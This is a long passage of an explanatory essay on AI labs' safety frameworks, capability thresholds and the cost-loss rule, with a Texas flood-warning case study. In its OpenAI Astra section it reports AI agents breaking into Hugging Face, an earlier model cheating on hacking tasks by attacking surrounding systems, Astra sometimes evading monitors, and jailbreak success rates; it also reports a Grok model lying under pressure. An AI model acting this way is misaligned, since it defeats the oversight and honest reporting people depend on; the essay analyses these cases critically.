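A lab's framework can be read the same way as the British strategy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, did this for twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026). They drew up 65 weighted criteria from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

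The criteria fall into four groups, and each counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34%, the highest overall. OpenAI came next with 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%.

| Group of criteria | Median of the twelve | Highest score | Score for combining the best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
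| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The totals are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal, and other industries took decades to develop the practices involved. The last column is a fairer comparison because it includes only commitments that at least one developer has already made. A typical developer could triple its score by adopting all of them.

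Two of the gaps resemble flaws in the British strategy. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Like the influenza planners, they had prepared mainly for dangers already on a list. The median score was 6% for measures against *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Labs mostly described research they hoped to do. This may be honest, since nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, but the safeguard does not exist yet.

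These scores measure what a company has written down, but it may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a *model card*, a public summary of a model's tests and properties, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Companies also earn marks for detail, whether or not the equipment they describe exists. Amazon scored highest on protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. Alyeska's plan might have scored quite well on a similar exercise. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%.

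The scores apply to frameworks from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the version that replaced it in February 2026.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a harsher critique in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic. Writing for themselves and not for the institute, they examined five frameworks available in early 2025 and objected that labs guard against the dangers they can foresee without estimating how much danger remains. Meta, for instance, considered a catastrophe only if its staff could identify a chain of causes leading to it. When nobody fully understands the system, failing to find such a chain is only weak evidence that none exists.

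The three writers want labs to publish their estimates of the total risk, the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, the reliability of the safeguards, and the remaining risk they would accept. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, tests have a 90% chance of finding it, and the safeguards that follow have a 95% chance of working. The chance that the model goes out without effective protection is then:

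0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145, or 14.5%

Even if a lab objects that it would be making the numbers up, Collman and colleagues argue that a rough guess is useful, because people would act differently on a 20% chance of disaster than on a 2% chance. This seems right if the lab also publishes its reasoning so that others can challenge it. Without that reasoning, a precise number could easily become another of Clarke's symbols of control.

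### Plans to make plans

Critics often complain that labs promise to decide later what to do. *I read every major AI lab’s safety plan so you don’t have to*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, calls this a "plan to make a plan". It covers the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by the time of OpenAI's o1 model. According to the essay, a real plan would name the tests and their dates, state which score triggers which safeguard, and give evidence that the test detects the danger and the safeguard stops it.

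The labs specified how often they would test. OpenAI promised new tests whenever *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. Anthropic set the threshold at four times and Google DeepMind at six. But they mostly left open which tests they would run, what result would count as dangerous, and exactly what they would do about it. Anthropic had not yet defined its safety level 4, although its chief executive thought models might reach it as early as 2025.

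Governments do this too. In December 2022, after several reviews of its preparations, the UK government published a new resilience framework. Hallett criticises it for promising to "consider a range of options" and "develop an action plan", with some deadlines as late as 2030 and, as an official admitted, no new money.

Labs can reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" for this reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. If a lab commits to one test, a later model may make the test worthless, and staff may keep running it because the policy requires it. British officials drew a similar lesson from Covid-19. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant at the health department, told the Inquiry that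 the department had relied too much on plans. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, said nobody can prepare a specific response to every eventuality, but some general capabilities are useful in many of them.

This is a good argument against trying to predict everything, but it does not justify vague promises. A lab can also describe, staff and rehearse a general capability, such as withdrawing a released model within an hour or restricting biology questions to vetted users. Vague plans go out of date as well, as the British strategy did over eight years. Vallance suggested giving critical documents an expiry date, after which officials must review them thoroughly. A lab could likewise describe its safeguards in detail for one model or for six months, and then write new rules.

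Frequent revision gives labs more chances to weaken their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025 without a clear explanation. They recommend that labs publish a list of changes with reasons, and they credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 revision at length.

### Five questions to ask of a plan

The failures in Alaska and Britain suggest five questions for any paragraph that promises protection.

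1. **Measure:** What exactly will someone do?
2. **Capacity:** Do the people, equipment and money exist now, on the scale the plan assumes?
3. **Owner:** Who has to do it, and does that person have the authority?
4. **Date:** By what day, or before what event, will it be ready?
5. **Evidence:** Who has tested it, and what happened?

Alyeska's plan named measures and an owner, but the company lacked the capacity to carry it out. A surprise drill would probably have revealed this. The British strategy failed on the first question, at least for prevention.

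A passage from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy shows how the questions apply to a lab's framework. It covers models that need the company's level 3 safeguards, which are for systems that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to specify in advance what evidence would show that such a system was "operating within the accepted risk range", and to define a process for reviewing its performance "on a reasonable cadence".

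Anthropic specified only half of the measure, since it promised to monitor the system but didn't say what it would count. The passage includes no staff or budget, so the question about capacity is unanswered. The owner is clear from elsewhere in the policy, which made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving releases and making sure there were enough resources. The duty applied whenever Anthropic released a model at this level, but the dates for monitoring are unclear because a "reasonable cadence" could mean every week or every year. Anthropic promised to decide later what would count as evidence. Some of the missing answers may be in the internal safeguards reports that the policy required, which an outside reader would have to request.

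A more definite version, with invented numbers, might read: "Starting on the day of release, a team of eight will read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a week, looking for any in which the model helped with biological weapons. If they find any, the Responsible Scaling Officer will restrict biology questions to vetted users within 24 hours."

This version answers the first four questions and is specific enough that a reader can see it would not work. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a team that reads 2,000 a week will find one about every ten years. The team would learn more by planting its own test attacks among the conversations and counting how many the lab's automatic monitors catch.

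## Setting the threshold at which action becomes due

In the invented commitment above, a single dangerous conversation triggers action. Someone has to choose that threshold, and planners often avoid doing so, as the swine flu advisers did in 1976. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for choosing one, which also explains why a sensible threshold looks foolish most of the time.

### The cost-loss rule

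Suppose a storm will hit a port with probability p. The port can secure its cranes and cargo in advance at a cost C of $2 million, which it must pay even if the storm never arrives. If the port does nothing and the storm arrives, it suffers a loss L of $100 million.

Doing nothing costs the port p × L on average, while protecting costs C. Protection is cheaper when C is less than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the *cost-loss rule*, which is to act when:

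p > C/L

For the port, C/L is 2/100, or 2%. If the forecast is 5%, doing nothing costs $5 million on average, so the port should spend the $2 million. If the forecast is 1%, it costs only $1 million, so the port should wait.

Most protection works only partly. If it prevents a share e of the loss, the port pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is now worthwhile when:

p > C/(e × L)

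The port's threshold rises to 4% if the protection prevents only half the loss, and to 20% if it prevents a tenth. If it prevents only 2%, it isn't worth buying even when the storm is certain. The weaker a safeguard is, the more likely the danger has to be before the safeguard is worth its cost, although people sometimes treat a weak safeguard as something to switch on early, just in case.

The rule compares averages, which suits a port that faces many storms. A port that one storm would bankrupt should act at a lower probability. The rule also assumes that whoever pays for protection would bear all of the loss. If $90 million of the damage would fall on the port's neighbours, a manager who counts only the port's own $10 million will wait until the forecast reaches 20%.

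### Why a good threshold produces false alarms

A port that acts whenever the chance is exactly 2% will see no storm on 98 of every 100 occasions. Many forecasts will be above the threshold, so the real proportion is lower, but it is usually still high. Imagine 1,000 days of accurate forecasts:

| Forecast chance of a storm | Days | Storms expected | Cost of protecting on all these days | Loss prevented |
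|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 900 | 4.5 | $1,800 million | $450 million |
| 3% | 80 | 2.4 | $160 million | $240 million |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | $40 million | $400 million |

With a 2% threshold, the port acts on 100 days, about 94 of which are false alarms, and spends $200 million to prevent $640 million of damage. A manager who is tired of false alarms might act only on the 20 days with the highest forecasts. That would cut the false alarms to 16 but leave the port $80 million worse off. Even with the 2% threshold, the port doesn't act before the four or five storms that arrive on days when the forecast was 0.5%.

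So a false alarm is poor evidence that the threshold was too low. But people who have secured the cranes 94 times for nothing may be slow to do it again. A planner can include that effect in C, which raises the threshold somewhat.

### From a probability to a capability

AI developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, not by probability. The cost-loss rule can still help a lab decide how sure it should be that a model has a dangerous ability before it acts. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. Under the rule, the lab should act once the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.1%. If there is a 1% chance that someone would use a model with the dangerous ability to cause the catastrophe, the lab should act once it thinks the model is 10% likely to have that ability, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

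These numbers are made up, and nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 5% one here. But when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of the safeguard, a lab shouldn't wait for proof. In practice, it can act whenever its tests don't rule the ability out.

The lab also has to decide what to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on severe risks, sets two levels of capability. OpenAI promises not to release a model with *High* capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with *Critical* capability, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

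In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes two GPT-5.6 models that fell below this threshold. They could find flaws and write pieces of an attack but could not complete one alone, so OpenAI rated them High. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" in the definition leave the company some room for judgement.

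The threshold should also include a margin for error. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete half of a set of tasks. Testers might underestimate it by 10 percentage points, and it might gain another 10 before the next test. The lab should then act at a score of 30%. OpenAI has allowed a margin of this kind less formally. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied its safeguards for High biological capability without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, according to wording preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. That December, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk in cybersecurity, according to the Bloomberg report *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025).

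Someone also has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees them. The decision also depends on the people who prepare the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

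Finally, the lab needs a rule for what to do when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a clear rule for its internal monitoring. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Few labs state an equally clear rule for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on inconclusive results.

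### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company had not established that the model had this capability.

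To guard against misuse, Anthropic used *classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor conversations, to block dangerous material on a narrow set of weapons topics. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it tightened security, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files.

More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial, according to Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy there. By the cost-loss rule, that lack of evidence does not make the decision a mistake. Anthropic's threshold required action while the risk was still uncertain, and a weapons test with a real pathogen was never an option. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were worthwhile, and Karnofsky himself is unsure that resistance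 to misuse on these few topics deserved all the effort it got.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI went through a similar process in August 2026, with much higher stakes. Its upcoming model, Astra, did so well in coding and hacking tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability, a rating it had never given any model. OpenAI was already tightening its controls because agents built on its other models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

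| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to change its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
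| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI acted before it had a final answer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's rules, which included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all of Astra's tool use, including during training. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of these rules. By 18 August, some training and tests had resumed under the new controls, but a significant number had not.

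The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. The two-week pause affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI has described this pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. In its post of 18 August, it gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it's hard to know how much the company would have paused on the test results alone.

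OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's protections when someone opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

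This is good evidence of a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence that it extends to "many" critical systems, since the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have resolved the doubt in favour of caution. Researchers can also test cybersecurity abilities directly, by safely running a real attack on their own computers. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding, whereas Anthropic's question about weapons was still open after nine months.

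### The case for releasing Astra

The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical, but OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk that criminals would use the model for attacks and the risk that the model would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI tried to stop criminals from misusing Astra by training it to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a refusal, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Refusals alone would not be enough, so OpenAI also ran classifiers, looked for patterns across a user's conversations and at first gave only a small group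 of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

To test whether the model would itself cause harm, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and stopped work that looked unauthorised.

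OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the best argument against relying on these results. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was meant as a backup in case training failed, but it had become less reliable just as the model became more dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. Six days after release, the company added to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

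OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable but did not put a number on it, so outsiders can't compare it with what would be lost by waiting. The company did report that one protection, internal monitoring, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work costs $1 billion a year, monitoring costs about $200 million. Monitoring that would prevent half of a $100 billion loss would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of that loss were above 0.4%.

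OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking. A low threshold should produce such interruptions. Suppose one task in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitors stop 90% of harmful tasks and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million tasks, they will stop nine harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Users will reasonably complain, and the company will have to resist raising the threshold far enough to end the complaints.

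### The promised new framework

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and last revised it in April 2025. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it would "evolve" the document to cover training as well as release, and to reflect what future models could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

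Under the old design, the main promise for a High model concerned its release, and safeguards during development became compulsory only at the Critical level. That left a gap, because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it, especially if developers let it run code and use tools during training.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so the April 2025 framework seems to be the current one in early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and argued that developers should have to write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*,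 which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and release.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties under Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's practice is now stricter in places than its main written policy. Staff may well keep following the stricter rules, but until OpenAI writes them into the policy, it can relax them without changing any formal commitment.

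### Three disputed thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI acted in these two cases when the evidence was unclear. In three other cases, critics think a company passed its own threshold without doing what it had promised. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes all three and includes the companies' replies. Its author, Gallagher, writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such commitments.

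#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026, the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards. Much later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

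OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also act independently over long periods. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear and required the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading is a problem even if the wording was unclear, because the company also said that it had no robust way to test for long-range independence. A safeguard that is due only when a model has some ability may never become due if nobody can test for that ability. OpenAI could have avoided this by assuming that the ability was present until a test could rule it out. It did much the same with Astra six months later.

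#### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

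The inference is plausible but unproven. Part of the gap between the two scores also comes from the extra thinking time, which the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro did not have. But Google's promise depended on what the update could do, and an increase this large looks material whichever model the update was built on. If the additional evaluations were thorough, Google may have kept its promise to test. Outsiders could not check this that week because they had only the evaluation of the older model.

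#### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI adopted an unusually precise threshold. It said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

A different limit for coding models might be reasonable, but xAI needed to state it before the test. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with coding models, since they often act on a computer with little supervision. A programmer also needs to know whether the model has run the tests it says it ran.

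The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher places this just below the limit, so it only makes sense as a rate of lying, although Gallagher calls it an honesty rate. The margin for error matters when a result is this close to the limit. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%. xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or less to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 50%.

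A numerical threshold is easy to check, but 50% also seems a strange place to set it. Few people would trust an adviser who lied under pressure 49% of the time, and nothing suggests that lying suddenly becomes more dangerous at 50%.

Each dispute was mainly about whether the rule applied. OpenAI argued over which models needed the safeguard, Google over whether it had a new model, and xAI over whether a coding model counted. A lab that writes a threshold should therefore also specify which models and versions it covers and who may grant an exception.

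### The pressure to find that a model is safe

A threshold is supposed to make a lab act, but the prospect of a burdensome action can influence the people who decide whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky made this argument about Anthropic's policy. He had helped design the original version and led the February 2026 rewrite, in which the company dropped its commitment to pause.

Under the earlier policy, the next thresholds called for much stronger safeguards, which many people understood to include protecting the model's weights from theft by foreign governments. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to have the protection ready by then without slowing development so much that it amounted to a pause. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He also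 thought the public would gain little, since competitors would continue development.

The result, in Karnofsky's words, was an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, and he felt similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track. Gallagher also reports that Karnofsky does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

The cost-loss rule shows why a lab can come under pressure to break its promise to act. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a lab expects to prevent it with a $1 billion safeguard, so it promises to act if the probability exceeds 1%. The safeguard then turns out to be unavailable, and the lab can keep its promise only through a pause that costs $20 billion. This raises the break-even probability to 20%. If the staff think the probability is 5%, the promise requires a pause that looks too expensive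 even when they count the harm to everyone.

They can argue openly for a different threshold, or they can persuade themselves that the probability is below 1%. Persuading themselves is easier and leaves less evidence. A lab that can afford the safeguard may also be tempted to do this, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $100 billion in harm, its break-even point for the $1 billion safeguard is 10% rather than 1%.

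Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure is persuasive because it is unflattering to his employer, but it also supports the policy change he wanted, so he had a reason to emphasise it. His view that nobody gave in is harder to assess. He was close to the decisions, but people are poor judges of whether pressure has affected their own reasoning or their colleagues'. To check his view, an outsider would need to see the borderline cases, including the test results and the staff estimates made before managers discussed the consequences.

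Karnofsky's solution was to separate the assessment from the penalty. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and a finding of high risk no longer automatically leads to a pause. This should make it easier to report risk honestly, but it also removes some of the pressure to act that made the threshold useful. Karnofsky credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its classifiers more resistant to misuse than it otherwise would have. He thinks that goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable.

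The Astra case fits this explanation. OpenAI made the finding despite the burden it imposed, but it was able to build what it judged to be enough protection to release the model 27 days after the first announcement. Its first step was also limited, since it paused only the work that broke the new security rules. Staff can more easily report an uncertain result when the immediate consequence is a few weeks of extra work. The decision is harder when a model crosses the line and the lab has no adequate safeguard and no prospect of one soon. A lab can prepare for that case by having people outside the product teams write down their probabilities before anyone works out the consequences of the finding for the lab.

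## Paying for protection before the disaster

Even when officials agree that a danger justifies protective measures, someone still has to pay for them. In Kerr County, Texas, local officials spent nine years looking for about $1 million to build a flood warning system. They had not built it when the Guadalupe River flooded on 4 July 2025 and killed more than 100 people in the county.

### Kerr County's search for $1 million

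The county has about 53,000 residents and many riverside summer camps. In 1987 a flood killed ten teenagers who were leaving one of the camps. The Upper Guadalupe River Authority, the public agency that manages the river there, then raised its property tax by 46% to pay for a warning system that was advanced for its time (Asch, 2025, *The Upper Guadalupe River Authority chose tax cuts*).

By 2016 a local committee considered that system antiquated and unreliable. Engineers proposed spending about $976,000 on water sensors at flood-prone road crossings and a centre to pass on the data, according to ABC News' *'We are very flood prone'* (2025). The county dropped sirens from the plan after residents and officials objected to the cost and the noise.

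Kerrville, the largest city in the county, voted 4–0 in 2017 against contributing $50,000. The county asked the state's emergency management agency for a share of federal disaster-prevention money. The agency rejected the first application because the county lacked the current hazard plan that federal rules required. The county tried again in 2018, asking for $694,000 and offering $231,000 of its own. By then the agency had 565 applications totaling $4.5 billion and about $1 billion to give out, according to Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds*. The agency gave priority to counties covered by the disaster declaration for Hurricane Harvey, which did not include Kerr.

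In 2021 the county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic aid, which it could have spent on flood warnings. It spent $7 million on radios for the sheriff and fire services and $1 million on stipends and raises for sheriff's employees. The Texas Tribune (2025) found that commissioners had discussed flood warning nearly two dozen times since 2016, but it isn't clear whether they knew they could use this money for it. In a county survey with 180 responses, 42% favoured rejecting the aid altogether.

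The last chance came from a flood fund that Texas had created in 2019. In 2024 the river authority applied to it for $1 million. The state offered a $50,000 grant and an interest-free loan of $950,000.

This result was strange because state officials had ranked the project second of nine eligible projects of its type (Cole-Chaney and Sopczynski 2024, *Flood Infrastructure Fund*). But the size of a grant depended mainly on local income. Kerr's was too high to qualify for a grant on that basis, so it got only the 5% that rural areas received. A College Station project that ranked last qualified for 40%. The fund also had enough money for all nine projects. They would have cost under $7.6 million in total, and the state aimed to spend about $37.5 million on projects of this type.

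The state's water board defended its formula to ProPublica, saying it wanted to support as many projects as possible. It gave the largest grants to the poorest places, which is reasonable, since they can raise the least themselves. But Tom Entsminger, who helped launch the fund, said staff had to set the grant shares before they knew how many places would apply, and that there was no "specific logic" behind the exact amounts. At least 90 local governments turned down the fund's money, and about $100 million went unused for years.

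State lawmakers blamed the river authority, and the terms of the loan support their criticism. Repaying $950,000 over 30 years would have cost about $31,700 a year, or 60 cents per resident. If the authority would otherwise have borrowed at 4%, those repayments would have been worth about $548,000 in 2024 money. Together, the grant and the savings on interest were worth about $450,000, nearly half the cost of the project.

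The authority also had a surplus of $3.4 million. Aton (2025), in *Texas lawmakers slam local decision to cut taxes*, reports that it spent $100,000 on flood warning and used most of the rest to cut its property tax. Local officials told ProPublica they had been unsure they could repay the loan and that the state could penalise them if they failed, but that worry is hard to reconcile with the surplus.

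The authority withdrew in October 2024, citing the 5% grant. That same month, local officials finished a hazard plan for the federal government, according to *Before Tragedy, Texas Repeatedly Rejected Pleas for Flood Alarm Funding* (Flavelle, Goodman and Fuller, 2025). In the plan, they called a flood in the next year "likely" and put the cost of a warning system at under $1 million.

This took little foresight, although people have since quoted it as an eerie prediction. The plan listed at least 106 floods since 1960, more than one a year. It did not predict a flood on the scale of July 2025, although it described the 0.2% yearly chance of a 500-year flood as "not negligible". KXAN's *Sheriff hints at after action review* (2025) reports that the plan gave the warning system medium priority and marked it "deferred".

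The river authority eventually bought an online dashboard of river conditions, signing a contract worth about $73,000 one month before the flood. The first meeting was due in mid-July.

### After the flood

That summer, state lawmakers set aside $50 million for sirens and gauges in 30 counties. Kerr County had to apply like the others. The river authority spent $1 million of its reserves on six sirens near the camps without waiting for the state money. By July 2026, the state had still not approved its plan or reimbursed it, according to Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*. Three of the six sirens sounded in another flood later that month.

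The price had also risen. Local officials now estimate that a full system, with more sirens, gauges and road warnings, would cost at least $14 million. Some of that money would pay for equipment the 2016 plan didn't include, so comparing the estimate with $1 million exaggerates the cost of delay.

The state preferred to fund sirens. Tom Moser, a former commissioner who led the local project team, thought it was a mistake to install sirens first and work out the rest later, but said "that's what the Legislature wants". Commissioners shelved flashing lights and barriers for flooded roads because the state had provided no money for them. Money provided after a disaster often pays for whatever people noticed was missing, which may not be what would help most next time.

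### A break-even sum

Was the original system worth buying, given what officials knew in 2024? Suppose, for illustration, that it would cost $2 million over 20 years, including upkeep, and save 10 lives in a severe flood.

Economists estimate the value of saving a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation used a value of $13.2 million for 2023.

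The system costs $100,000 a year, and the 10 lives are worth $130 million. By the cost-loss rule, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a flood exceeds:

$100,000 / $130,000,000 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

The break-even figure is one flood in 1,300 years, or a yearly chance of about 0.08%. The county's own plan put the yearly chance of a 500-year flood at 0.2%, more than twice that.

The weakest assumption is that the system would save 10 lives. The 2016 design had no sirens, so it relied on officials to pass along the warning, and the three officials in charge were asleep or out of town on the night of the flood. If the warning had only a one-in-ten chance of reaching people in time, the break-even chance would rise to about 0.8% a year.

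Even then, past deaths suggest that the system was worth its cost. In its 2024 application, quoted in ABC News' *Flood risk in Kerr County, Texas, was no secret to officials* (2025), the river authority counted about 35 flood deaths in the county since 1932. At $100,000 a year, the system would have had to prevent only one death every 130 years to justify its cost, and at the rate since 1932, the county would expect about 49 flood deaths in that time.

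### Why a good sum loses the argument

The county would have had to find the money for protection, while the $130 million benefit would have been in lives saved, which don't appear in anyone's accounts. Michigan Public's *Kerr County struggled to fund flood warnings* (2025) contrasts flood protection with water supply, which a public body can charge residents for. The river authority had turned its attention to water supply in the 2000s.

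Many of the people at risk also lived elsewhere. Campers and tourists don't pay Kerr County's property tax, so local taxpayers would have paid to protect many people from outside the county. Each possible payer could also reasonably hope that another would pay instead. The city left it to the county, which looked to the state and federal governments.

Timing makes this worse. If a severe flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official who serves for four years has a 96% chance of never seeing one. The official who pays for the system will probably have to defend the bill without being able to show that the system saved anyone. The county could have afforded the project, which cost about as much as it spent on courthouse security every two years, according to MPR News' *A decade of missed opportunities*. But courthouse security is in the budget every year, so nobody has to make a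 new case for it.

### What voters reward

Perhaps officials neglect prevention because voters do. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by matching presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 US counties with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments to people after a disaster, while preparedness included flood protection and planning. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, in effect comparing each county with itself over time.

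Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, and doubling that spending raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. Preparedness spending had no effect on votes on average, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage before the next election and about $15 in the long run.

They suggest several explanations. A relief payment goes to a particular person, who knows where it came from. A levee protects everyone a little, often after the politician who built it has left office, and nobody can see the damage it prevented.

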